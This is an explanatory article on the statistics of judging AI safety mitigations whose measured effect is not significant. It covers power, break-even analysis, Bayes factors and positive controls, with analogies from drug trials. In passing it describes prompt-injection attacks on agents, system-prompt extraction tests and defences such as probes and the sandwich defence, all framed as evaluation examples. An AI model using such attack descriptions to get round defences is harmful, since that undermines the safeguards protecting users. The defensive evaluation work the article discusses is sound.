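# Deciding whether to keep a safety mitigation when its effect cannot be detected

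## The decision and three ways to make it

A safety mitigation is any measure developers add to an AI system to reduce harm, such as a filter, a training rule or a warning. Developers test a mitigation by attacking the system with and without it and counting how often the attacks work. Sometimes the two counts are so close that nobody can tell whether the mitigation had any effect, but the developers must still decide whether to keep it. Regulators of medicines and cars faced similar decisions long before AI developers did.

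The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes several types of mitigation. Some limit what a model learns, for example by removing text about weapons from its training data. Some train the model to refuse. Others work outside the model, such as classifiers that scan requests and answers, or checks on who may use the system. These mitigations have drawbacks. Classifiers add delay and require more computation, and an overcautious model refuses legitimate medical questions.

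### One filter and 800 prompts

Suppose a company has built a filter to stop its AI system from giving harmful answers. Its safety team collects attack prompts, which are messages written to get harmful answers from the system. The team sends 400 of them without the filter and gets 12 harmful answers, or 3%. It sends another 400 of the same kind with the filter and gets 8, or 2%. Outside the test, the system receives a million risky requests a month. Each harmful answer costs 500 dollars, whoever ends up paying, and the filter costs a million dollars a month to run.

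An evaluation is a test like this one, in which a team feeds a system a set of inputs and scores the outputs. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the harmful outcome. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that developers routinely use this rate to argue that a mitigation made a system safer. In the example, the rate fell by 1 percentage point, a third of its starting value, which looks like a decent result. The test is also an ordinary size. HarmBench, one of the most widely cited public sets of attack prompts, contains 400, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

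### How much 12 against 8 means

The company cares about all the attacks of this kind that people might send, not these 800 prompts in particular. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a huge, unseen population of possible questions. Similarly, *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar ones. The company's decision depends on this wider accuracy, but the test measures accuracy on its own prompts.

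Because of sampling noise, the number of harmful answers would vary between sets of 400 prompts even if the system stayed the same. If the true attack success rate were 3%, about 95% of such sets would give between 6 and 18 harmful answers. Eight is within that range, so the team could easily have seen it even if the filter had no effect.

The standard error expresses the typical size of this noise. For a success rate p measured on n prompts, Miller gives the formula

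standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

which works out at 0.85 percentage points without the filter and 0.70 points with it. To get the standard error of the difference, one squares both, adds them and takes the square root:

√(0.85² + 0.70²) ≈ 1.10 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference. Here it is 1.0 ± 2.2 points, or about −1.2 to +3.2, where positive values mean the filter reduces harm. If the team repeated the test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true reduction.

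A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when its 95% interval excludes zero. Here the interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant. If the filter had no effect, noise alone would still produce a gap at least this large in either direction more than a third of the time. The team has a null result, which means the difference is too small, given the noise, to distinguish from zero.

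This finding doesn't show that the filter does nothing, because the interval is also consistent with a filter that removes most of the harm or one that increases it somewhat. A test's power is how often it would detect a real effect of a given size. Kaur puts the power at only 18.7% for a test set the size of HarmBench when a mitigation halves a 1% harm rate.

The interval would probably have been narrower if the team had sent the same 400 prompts to both versions and compared the results prompt by prompt, because a prompt that defeats one version tends to defeat the other. Miller recommends such paired comparisons whenever they are practical. But the calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, and real test sets often contain groups of near-identical items. Allowing for this made the standard error about three times as large in one reading-comprehension benchmark that Miller examined.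 Even with several thousand questions, noise alone can often explain a 2-point difference between two models' scores, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper that accompanies a software library for such calculations.

The example also makes the big assumption that a risky request from the public succeeds as often as a test prompt does. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that an attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers chose and on who or what judged the answers. They worry more about errors from these choices than about sampling noise, and a larger sample does not reduce such errors.

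### Null results in published tests

In July 2026 Anthropic published a comparison much like the one in the example. It tested its model Claude Opus 5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The tests were run with and without probes, which are detectors that inspect incoming material before the model acts on it. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extended reasoning, attacks succeeded 0.39% of the time without probes and 0.43% of the time with them. That is one more success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic called the difference "not distinguishable from noise". The attempts also provide less information than 2,800 independent ones would, because all the successes in each condition came from a single scenario out of 14.

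In coding tasks, by contrast, the attack success rate with reasoning on fell from 0.56% to 0.18% when Anthropic enabled probes, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell from 13 of 40 to 4. A team that had seen only the first comparison would have had little reason to think the probes worked. Anthropic keeps them on at all times in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products.

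*Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of ways to help AI agents recover when a tool fails silently, found no clear difference in any of six control comparisons of 50 to 114 pairs each. The tests could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 17 to 23 percentage points, and the researchers warn that such results "cannot be interpreted as equivalence".

A measure with a null result may also still have changed the system's behaviour. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much of a system's refusals can be credited to guardrails, tested a modification to a defence called Semantic-Smooth. The modification changed 96 of 100 responses on one model and all 100 on another, but attack success moved by only 2 to 3 points, which was not significant.

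### The break-even effect

Whether a 1-point reduction is large or small depends on what the filter costs. The break-even effect is the reduction in harm at which a mitigation's benefit equals its cost. For the filter it takes two divisions:

1,000,000 dollars ÷ 500 dollars per harmful answer = 2,000 harmful answers a month

2,000 harmful answers ÷ 1,000,000 requests = 0.2 percentage points

The filter is worth keeping if it prevents more than 2,000 harmful answers a month. The table shows the same calculation for other possible values of the true reduction, including both ends of the confidence interval.

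| True reduction (points) | Harmful answers prevented per month | Harm avoided | Net gain after paying for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −12,000 | −$6 million | −$7 million |
| 0 | 0 | $0 | −$1 million |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | $1 million | $0 |
| 1.0 | 10,000 | $5 million | $4 million |
| 3.2 | 32,000 | $16 million | $15 million |

(The last row is possible only if the true rate without the filter is above 3%, which 12 successes in 400 do not exclude.)

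The break-even effect is less than a fifth of the standard error, so the test is far too imprecise for the company to tell whether the filter is worth its cost or wastes a million dollars a month. The test would have been almost as unhelpful if the counts had been 12 and 11.

The method comes from the economics of regulation. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) recommends that government agencies that cannot quantify a rule's benefits ask how high those benefits would have to be to justify the costs. One example is a 2014 US rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost between 546 and 620 million dollars, and could quantify benefits of only 265 to 396 million. It went ahead anyway, citing among other things the lifelong anguish of parents who run over their own children. Sunstein estimates that, on most reasonable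 assumptions, the shortfall was at least 200 million dollars, so the rule made sense only if the unquantified benefits were worth at least that much. The filter decision has a different unknown, because the company has a dollar value for each harmful answer but does not know how many the filter prevents.

### Who pays for a wrong decision

The company can keep or drop the filter, which either works or does not. In the table below, "works" means a true reduction of 1 point, and "does not work" means a true reduction of zero.

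| | The filter works | The filter does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | Correct. 10,000 fewer harmful answers a month, for a net gain of $4 million. | Error. The company pays $1 million a month for nothing, and users put up with needless refusals and delay. |
| **Drop** | Error. 10,000 avoidable harmful answers a month, for a net loss of $4 million. The people harmed bear most of it. | Correct. The company saves $1 million a month and nobody is worse off. |

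The two errors affect different people. A useless filter costs the company money and draws complaints from its customers. Even a safeguard that works can burden users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger hacking skills, and that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests as a result. The burden can be heavy. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests that triggered an earlier model's safeguards, reports that the model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

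The harm from dropping a filter that works is harder to see. The harmful answers can hurt people who have never used the system or heard of the filter.

The amount of evidence the decision needs depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Kaur calculates this for the decision to release a model. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and the model initially seems as likely to be safe as unsafe, then a clean test has to raise the odds that it is safe by a factor of a hundred before release makes sense. For the filter, the ratio in the table is only 4 to 1, and it is based on an assumed 1-point reduction. If the true reduction were 0.3 points, dropping the filter would lose half a million dollars a month, which is less than the million a useless filter wastes. The ratio therefore depends on the size of the reduction, which the test did not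 determine.

### Three policies

One policy is to keep the filter based on prior belief, meaning what the team thought about its effect before the test. The strongest reason is that 800 prompts may be weak evidence compared with what the team already knows about how the filter works and how similar filters have performed. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that developers tend to rely on several layers of protection. A layer can be worth having even if it doesn't show a large effect by itself.

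A second policy is to leave the filter out until a test shows that it works. Without such a rule, measures that do nothing accumulate, cost money and give false comfort. Medicine is the usual precedent. Kaur traces medicine's requirement for adequately sized, pre-registered trials to disasters such as thalidomide, which came after regulators took the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety.

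The company can also weigh the known costs against the unmeasured benefit, and keep the filter if it thinks a reduction of more than 0.2 points is likely enough to justify the expense. The main argument for this policy is that the company has to choose now, whether or not it has good data. Engineers and accountants can also argue more usefully about whether the filter is likely to prevent 2,000 harmful answers a month than about whether it works.

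### Adopting a filter and removing one

The same choice arises for a filter that has been running for years, and in principle the analysis is the same. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), White House guidance which the government rescinded in January 2025, required agencies to analyze repealing or modifying a regulation in the same way as issuing a new one. Likewise, leaving aside any one-off cost of making the change, the filter has to prevent 2,000 harmful answers a month to be worth running, whether the company is deciding whether to install it or switch it off.

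In practice, deciding whether to keep an existing filter differs from deciding whether to add a new one. If proof is required, a new filter stays out until someone shows that it helps. For an existing filter, somebody must first decide whether its defenders have to show that it helps or its critics have to show that removing it is safe. An existing filter has an operating record, but there may well be no clean comparison with and without it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) found that companies rarely tested their models both before and after adding safeguards. Engineers may also have built later defences on the assumption that the filter would stay, so removing it could do more damage than never adding it would have done.

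A developer can also relax a mitigation instead of removing it entirely. Anthropic adjusted the classifiers for Fable 5.1 so that they wrongly block fewer requests than the classifiers for the previous model, Fable 5, did at launch. The Fable 5.1 classifiers still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

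## How much evidence a null result carries

Doctors often call a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to the word because it implies that the trial has shown the treatments to be equally good. Usually the trial has only failed to show that they differ. The company likewise has no clear evidence that its filter has an effect, and no evidence that it doesn't.

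One of Altman and Bland's examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation they reported suggested they needed 1,800. Even if the difference they considered worthwhile was real, they had only a 5% chance of a significant result. Two identical treatments would also produce a significant result 5% of the time, so a null result was about equally likely whether or not the difference existed. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Their 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

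Mistakes like this can lead to deaths. An overview of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, found that they cut deaths after a heart attack by 22%. Only five of the individual trials had found a significant effect, and Altman and Bland say doctors took a long time to recognize streptokinase's value because the other trials' results weren't significant.

Researchers still often misread a non-significant finding as showing no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles misread it this way, while only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the study missed a real effect. They counted soft wording, such as saying that two groups were similar, as a misreading, so a more lenient standard would give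 a lower estimate of how often the mistake occurs.

Altman and Bland accept that it is usually reasonable to turn down a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. They are less comfortable with this where public health is at stake, and doubt that a lack of evidence always justifies doing nothing.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

A null result means little if the test's power was low, because the test would then probably have missed a real effect anyway.

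Suppose the filter cuts the attack success rate from 3% to 2%. The standard error of the difference is 1.10 points, so the team needs to measure a difference of about 1.96 × 1.10 ≈ 2.2 points to get a significant result. But its measurements will centre on the true difference of 1.0 points, so noise has to add a little over one standard error to reach 2.2. This happens about 15% of the time, which is the test's power. The other 85% or so of the time, the company would miss a filter worth 4 million dollars a month.

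To find out how many prompts the team should have used, one turns the calculation round. For 80% power, a common target, the number of prompts in each arm (with and without the filter) is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 3% and 2%, the answer is about 3,800 prompts per arm, more than nine times what the team used. The required number grows quickly as the effect shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting the filter's break-even effect of 0.2 points would take about 110,000 prompts per arm.

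The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test of a given size would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. With 400 prompts per arm, it is about 2.6 percentage points, so the filter would have to cut the rate from 3% to about 0.4% for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Some researchers now publish the minimum detectable effect with their results. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of privacy leaks by agents that operate computers, gives 11.7 points for its main comparison of 117 cases per arm and 17.2 points for a smaller one of 50. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, reports 6 to 10 points with 313 prompts. Its follow-up on 119 prompts found a 6-point difference in the expected direction, but the minimum detectable effect was 13.1 points. The paper therefore describes the result as underpowered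 agreement and does not claim a replication.

Kaur calculates the power of eight widely used test suites to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate. With a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction only, power ranges from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. Reaching 80% would take 3,679 prompts per arm, or 4,670 with the usual two-sided test. For more common harms, at a rate of 8%, half of the suites have enough power. Kaur assumed these harm rates, and the calculation distinguishes the suites only by their number of prompts. The smallest suite measures needless refusals and the largest consists of multiple-choice questions, so the figures show what tests of these sizes could detect and don't rank the suites by quality.

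A team should choose the effect size for a power calculation before it sees the results. If it uses the measured difference instead, the calculated power is only another way of expressing the result's statistical significance. The 1-point reduction is a sensible choice for the filter because it would be worth far more than the filter costs, even though it is also what the team measured.

### How far the result should change the company's mind

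A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

A non-significant result has a probability of about 0.85 if the filter cuts the rate by 1 point, and 0.95 if it does nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.89. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the test should now put the chance that the filter works at 47%.

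The table shows how this changes with the size of the test. The last column assumes that the filter either cuts the rate by 1 point or does nothing, and that both possibilities seemed equally likely before the test.

| Prompts per arm | Power against a 1-point reduction | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Chance that the filter works, after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15% | 2.6 | 47% |
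| 1,000 | 30% | 1.8 | 42% |
| 3,800 | 80% | 1.0 | 17% |
| 110,000 | almost 100% | 0.2 | close to 0% |

So the company's null result is very little reason to doubt the filter, though a null result from 3,800 prompts per arm would be a good reason.

The company also knows the counts behind its non-significant result. Counts of 12 against 8 are about 1.5 times as likely if the filter cuts the rate by 1 point as they are if it does nothing, so someone who started out 50% confident that the filter works should end up about 60% confident. The null result is therefore weak evidence *for* the filter. No other effect size would make that evidence stronger, because a 1-point reduction fits the counts best.

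Significance tests can give evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. Halsey recommends other methods to biologists who want to support a claim of no effect, including the equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a stated margin, and the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that averages over a range of possible effect sizes instead of picking one.

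Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, calculated Bayes factors for 35 fertility trials from four leading medical journals. In 22 trials, the result was non-significant and the data were at least three times as probable under no effect as under an effect. In four others, the data did not clearly favour either hypothesis. Most of the null results were therefore evidence against a treatment effect. But these trials were mostly large, and ten of the 12 most recent had at least 700 participants. A similar calculation for the filter gives a Bayes factor of about 0.6, which is inconclusive on the scale Gao and colleagues used.

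The Bayes factor of 0.6 is slight evidence that the filter is useless, whereas the ratio of 1.5 was slight evidence that it works. They differ because the Bayes factor also allows for very large effects, which fit the counts of 12 and 8 badly. Neither figure is far enough from 1 to settle whether the filter works.

### Tests that find no harm at all

Sometimes a test produces no harmful answers. Kaur works out how much such a clean result says about a single system. Suppose an unsafe system would give harmful answers at a rate pᵤ and an acceptable one at a lower rate pₛ. After n prompts without a harmful answer,

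likelihood ratio = [(1 − pᵤ) ÷ (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

The smaller this number, the more strongly a clean result favours the acceptable system. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, it is about 0.07, so the acceptable system is about 14 times as likely as the other to produce a clean result. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is 0.77, so a clean result provides hardly any evidence, because both systems would usually pass.

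The next table gives Kaur's figures for how many prompts a clean test needs when the acceptable system's harm rate is half the unsafe system's.

| Harm rate of the unsafe system | To shift the odds by a factor of 2 | By a factor of 10 | By a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Kaur uses these numbers to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. For harms that occur about once in a hundred attempts, existing test suites are large enough for a clean result to be strong evidence of safety. Even one harmful answer in 520 would suggest that the system is acceptable, because an unsafe one should have produced about five. The same suites are far too small to test for harms that occur once in ten thousand attempts.

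A simpler way to report a clean test is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a test of n independent prompts finds no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3 ÷ n. This limit is the harm rate p that would give a clean test only 5% of the time, and solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n for large n. If the company's filtered system had given no harmful answers to 400 prompts, its true harm rate could still have been as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 harmful answers a month at a million risky requests a month.

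These calculations assume that the attacks in the test would work on a vulnerable system. A team can check this by running the attacks on a positive control, a system it already knows to be vulnerable.

### Judging one system or comparing two

A test can give useful evidence of how safe a system is without showing whether a particular defence helped. The filtered system gave 8 harmful answers to 400 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 0.9% to 3.9%. If the company had promised a customer a rate below 5% on attacks like these, the test would support that promise, whether the filter lowered the rate or the system was already that safe without it.

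Comparing two systems' harm rates takes much more data than testing whether one system's rate is below a limit. Kaur finds that 299 prompts are enough to give a system with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing without a harmful answer. Telling that system apart from one with half the rate takes the 3,679 prompts per arm given above. The comparison needs more because it has sampling noise from both arms and has to detect a difference of half a percentage point, while the first test only has to rule out a rate of 1%.

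Developers can easily confuse claims about a whole system with claims about a single defence. A system card that reports a low attack success rate with all defences switched on supports a claim about the whole system, but it provides no evidence that any single defence is worth keeping.

### Prompts that resemble each other

The calculations so far treat the prompts as independent, but ten prompts from the same template provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

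Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. Even a weak correlation matters. In Kaur's examples with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for families of 10 and 3.4 for families of 25.

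If the company's prompts came in families of 10 with that correlation, each arm of 400 prompts would provide about as much information as 210 independent prompts. The power to detect a 1-point reduction would drop from 15% to about 10%, and the team would need roughly 7,300 prompts per arm instead of 3,800.

A similar problem arises when a team samples several answers to each prompt. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and Kaur points out that the card does not give the number of bad responses among them. That number is the one users would care about, because they receive individual responses.

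### Noise from the run itself

Two runs of the same test on the same system can also give different results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several AI coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Differences remained even when they set the models to always pick the most likely next word, which in theory should make every run identical. They warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be just noise.

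Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, traced such differences to their cause using 400 cases from Agent Security Bench, in which an AI agent has two legitimate tools and an attacker tries to get it to use a third, malicious one. The benchmark lists the tools in an order that depends on the hash seed, a number that Python picks at random each time it starts. Although the seed has nothing to do with the agent's security, changing it flipped up to 17% of one agent's results between success and failure. Many of the flips cancelled out, but the attack success rates of that agent's undefended runs still differed by up to 5 points.

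This noise made it hard to judge the sandwich defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result to keep the agent on that task. The defence cut the attack success rate by 4.5 points with one seed and by 1.8 points with another. Changing the seed alone could produce differences that large, so a team with only these two comparisons could not have told whether the defence worked.

Fixing the seed gives every run the same arbitrary tool order, which makes the result repeatable but no more accurate. Sorting the tools by name was worse. The malicious tools in this benchmark have names that start with a capital letter, which a computer sorts ahead of lower-case names, and some agents favour whichever tool comes first. Sorting by name raised one agent's attack success rate by 18.8 points compared with the reverse order.

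Software faults can also make a harmful defence look neutral. Bounite and Iklassov tested another defence, which puts markers around the user's task, on a model called Mistral-Nemo-12B. The benchmark reported an attack success rate of 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it. But the model's software had rejected up to 71 of the 400 defended cases because of their format, and the benchmark counted these as failed attacks. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the rate rose from 30.3% without the defence to 35.6% with it. The rise was too small to pass the researchers' strictest test, but it is still some evidence of harm, which the benchmark's original figures did not show.

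### How averaging recovers small effects

If noise comes from the run, a team can reduce it by running the test several times and averaging. Bounite and Iklassov replaced the benchmark's tool order with a random shuffle for each case and drew a new set of shuffles for every run. They show that the typical noise in the averaged attack success rate is then

standard deviation = √(I ÷ (2 × n × K))

where I is the share of cases on which two runs disagree, n is the number of cases and K is the number of runs. For the agent in the sandwich comparison, two runs disagreed on 13.6% of the 400 cases. The noise in a single run was therefore about 1.3 points, and averaging eight runs reduced it to about 0.5.

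They removed more of the noise by using the same eight sets of shuffles with and without the defence. A tool order that happened to favour the attacker then did so in both arms, and its effect largely cancelled out when they compared the two. Before starting, they wrote down how many runs they would make and how they would analyse them, and they used shuffles they had never tried before.

The attack success rate was lower with the defence in all eight pairs of runs, by 3.5 to 6.0 points (4.8 on average). If the defence did nothing, the rate would be equally likely to be higher or lower with it in each pair, and all eight pairs would go the same way only 2 times in 256, or 0.8% of the time. Bounite and Iklassov doubled this to 1.6% because they tested two agents. The defence showed no clear effect on the other agent.

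A simulation in the same study shows roughly how much power averaging can add. The researchers planted artificial defences of known strength in their data. Six runs per arm detected a 3-point effect every time, while a single run per arm detected it only 29.5% of the time. The extra runs need more computing time, and eight runs per arm took between 8 and 38 hours on the researchers' graphics processors.

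Averaging reduces only the noise that differs from run to run, so it can't correct for the choice of prompts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a worked example by Miller in which sampling more responses per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Sampling still more responses would eventually stop helping, because the questions are also a limited sample. If the same 12 prompts defeated the company's unfiltered system every time, rerunning the test would add no information, and the company would need new prompts. The 4.8-point result shows that the sandwich defence helped one agent on those 400 cases, but a different set of attacks could give a different figure.

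Rerunning a test with identical prompts can make its results look more precise than they are, because changing a few words in the prompts could move them. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared rerunning identical prompts with rewording them without changing their meaning. On tests of how well models call software tools, rewording produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning.

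### False alarms from small tests

A significant result is also more likely to be a false alarm when the test is small. At the 5% significance level, a useless filter should give a significant result only 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. But a small test misses most real effects, so false alarms make up a larger share of its significant results. Suppose half of all filters cut harm by 1 point and half do nothing. With 400 prompts per arm, about one in seven filters that showed a significant benefit would be useless. With 3,800 prompts per arm, about one in 33 would be.

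A small test also tends to overstate the real effects it detects. With 400 prompts per arm, the team needs to measure a reduction of roughly 2 points to get a significant result. If the true reduction is 1 point, a measured reduction that reaches significance will usually be at least twice that.

Teams often skip the significance test and react to a difference that looks big. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Phantom Gains* how this could have misled them when they tested whether self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. On a probe with 10 prompts, the refusal rate fell by 10 points. The result was believable because other researchers had reported that self-training can erode safety. But with 10 prompts, the rate falls by 10 points if the model switches from refusal to compliance on a single prompt.

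When they used 50 prompts and sampled four answers to each, the drop disappeared. They then ran this larger probe three times on the same stored models. For one training method, the refusal rate fell by 1.5 points in the first run, 11.5 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Only the second drop was significant. A team that ran the probe once and happened to get the second result could have published a finding that self-training damages safety.

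Even the larger probe had less statistical power than 200 independent answers would give, because its 200 answers came from only 50 prompts and answers to the same prompt tended to agree. The design effect was between 1.8 and 2.8. Xu and colleagues calculate that the probe could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more. They conclude that any real change is smaller than that, which is a little too confident, because the probe would usually but not always detect an 11-point change, and the confidence interval from the second run extends to a drop of almost 20. They are more justified in declining to say that self-training leaves refusals intact. They say that settling the question would take a probe several times larger, with more prompts rather than more answers to each one.

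## When a test cannot tell a working defence from a useless one

More prompts reduce noise, but they don't help if the conditions of the test keep the defence from making any difference. Such a test lacks what drug regulators call assay sensitivity. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of international guidance on drug trials, defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. When a drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or researchers designed or ran the trial in a way that could not have shown that it does. A clear difference between two treatments is evidence that the trial could tell them apart, but after a null result, researchers have to look for that evidence elsewhere.

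Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) provided an extreme example in a deliberately absurd trial, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*. They screened 92 aircraft passengers and persuaded 23 to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack. Those 23 jumped from stationary aircraft at an average altitude of 0.6 metres, while the passengers who did not take part were flying at an average of 9,146 metres and 800 km/h. None of the jumpers died or suffered a major injury, with or without a parachute, according to *Do parachutes prevent death major traumatic injury*, a summary in ENTtoday, a magazine for ear, nose and throat doctors.

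Enrolling 23 million people instead of 23 would have given much the same result. Hardly anyone suffers a major injury in a jump from 0.6 metres, so a parachute has almost nothing to prevent. A bigger trial would only have narrowed the confidence interval around zero, which a careless reader could have taken as stronger evidence that parachutes are useless.

### Why power is not enough

A power calculation assumes an effect size. It doesn't check whether a defence's real-world benefit would appear in the test at all. A test can lack assay sensitivity because its power is low or because its conditions are unsuitable.

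Suppose the company's filter works only on disguised requests, in which the sender conceals what they are asking for. These make up 20% of the risky requests the system receives, and the filter cuts their success rate from 10% to 5%. The other 80% succeed 1.25% of the time whether or not the filter is on. The overall rates are then the 3% and 2% of the original example:

without the filter: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 3%

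with the filter: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 2%

If the team's prompts include no disguised requests, both arms of the test have a true rate of 1.25%. With 110,000 prompts per arm, the observed difference would be close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 percentage points on either side. That interval would almost certainly exclude the break-even effect of 0.2 points, so the company would confidently drop a filter worth 4 million dollars a month.

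A test made up entirely of disguised requests would overstate the overall effect, showing a reduction of 5 points when the true figure is 1. But it would be much more sensitive, with a power of about 77% instead of 15% at 400 prompts per arm. If the team knew that a fifth of real requests were disguised, it could multiply the measured reduction by 0.2 to estimate the overall effect.

Teams can rarely be sure that their prompts are suitable. Suppose this one thinks there is a 30% chance that its prompts can't bring out the filter's effect. The probability of a null result from a filter that works is then

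0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × (1 − power)

The 0.95 appears because a test that cannot detect the filter's effect gives a non-significant result as often as it would if the filter were useless. The table again assumes that, before the test, a 1-point reduction and no effect are equally likely.

| Prompts per arm | Chance that the filter works after a null result, if the prompts are certainly suitable | The same, with a 30% chance that they are not |
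|---|---|---|
| 400 | 47% | 48% |
| 3,800 | 17% | 31% |
| 110,000 | close to 0% | 23% |

The doubt hardly matters with 400 prompts, because the null result was weak evidence anyway. It matters a great deal with more prompts, because the last column never falls below 23% however many the team adds. To get below 23%, the team needs evidence that the test can detect a working defence.

### Positive controls

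Drug researchers can get that evidence from a trial in which some patients take the new drug, some a placebo and some a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the new drug probably doesn't work. If neither beats the placebo, the trial could not have identified a working drug. The FDA says this is a real danger in trials for depression, anxiety, seasonal allergies and several other conditions. Many good trials have shown that the standard drugs for these conditions work, but other well-run trials regularly fail to show it. Patients on placebo often improve a lot, and the drugs' effects may be small or variable.

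The known drug in such a trial is a positive control. In a test of AI defences, the equivalent is a third arm with a defence known to work. A system known to be vulnerable can also serve as a positive control, and it tests the scoring as well as the attacks. Similarly, the FDA recommends that researchers who want to show that a drug doesn't cause a particular side effect ordinarily include another drug that does.

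Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) used an undefended system in this way in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They hid three secrets in an AI system's instructions and built an automated attacker to extract them. The undefended system revealed its full instructions almost immediately, so when versions with certain defences leaked nothing, the researchers could rule out an ineffective attacker as the explanation. The company's test passes the same check because its unfiltered system gave 12 harmful answers, but the parachute trial fails it because nobody in the empty-backpack group was hurt.

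A positive control is a fair check only if its effect is about as large as the one the team is looking for. A defence that stopped every attack would show a significant benefit in the company's test almost every time, because the team would be comparing about 12 harmful answers with none. That result would not show that the test could detect a 1-point reduction. An older filter known to prevent a third of harmful answers would be a fairer control, but the team would need far more than 400 prompts per arm to detect its effect reliably.

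The control also has to depend on the same features of the test as the new filter. If the older filter catches plain requests and the new one is meant to catch disguised ones, the older filter could perform well on a test with no disguised requests, and the team would wrongly conclude that the test was suitable for the new filter.

The FDA also points out that most mistakes in running a trial blur the difference between treatments, so researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to be careful than those who want to show one. A team that wants to get rid of an expensive filter has much the same incentive as researchers who hope to find no difference.

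### How a test can hide a real benefit

The FDA lists several ways in which a trial can make an effective drug look ineffective. Each has a rough counterpart in AI testing.

| In a drug trial | In a test of an AI defence |
|---|---|
| Patients don't take the drug | The team misconfigures the filter, or the prompts bypass it |
| The patients are a group that responds poorly to the drug | The prompts are of a kind the filter was never meant to stop |
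| Other medicines leave less room for improvement | Other defences already block the attacks |
| Patients tend to recover without treatment | The model refuses nearly all the prompts by itself |
| Some patients don't have the disease | Some prompts would do no harm even if the model answered them |
| Assessors who expect improvement record normal readings | The judge marks harmful answers as safe |

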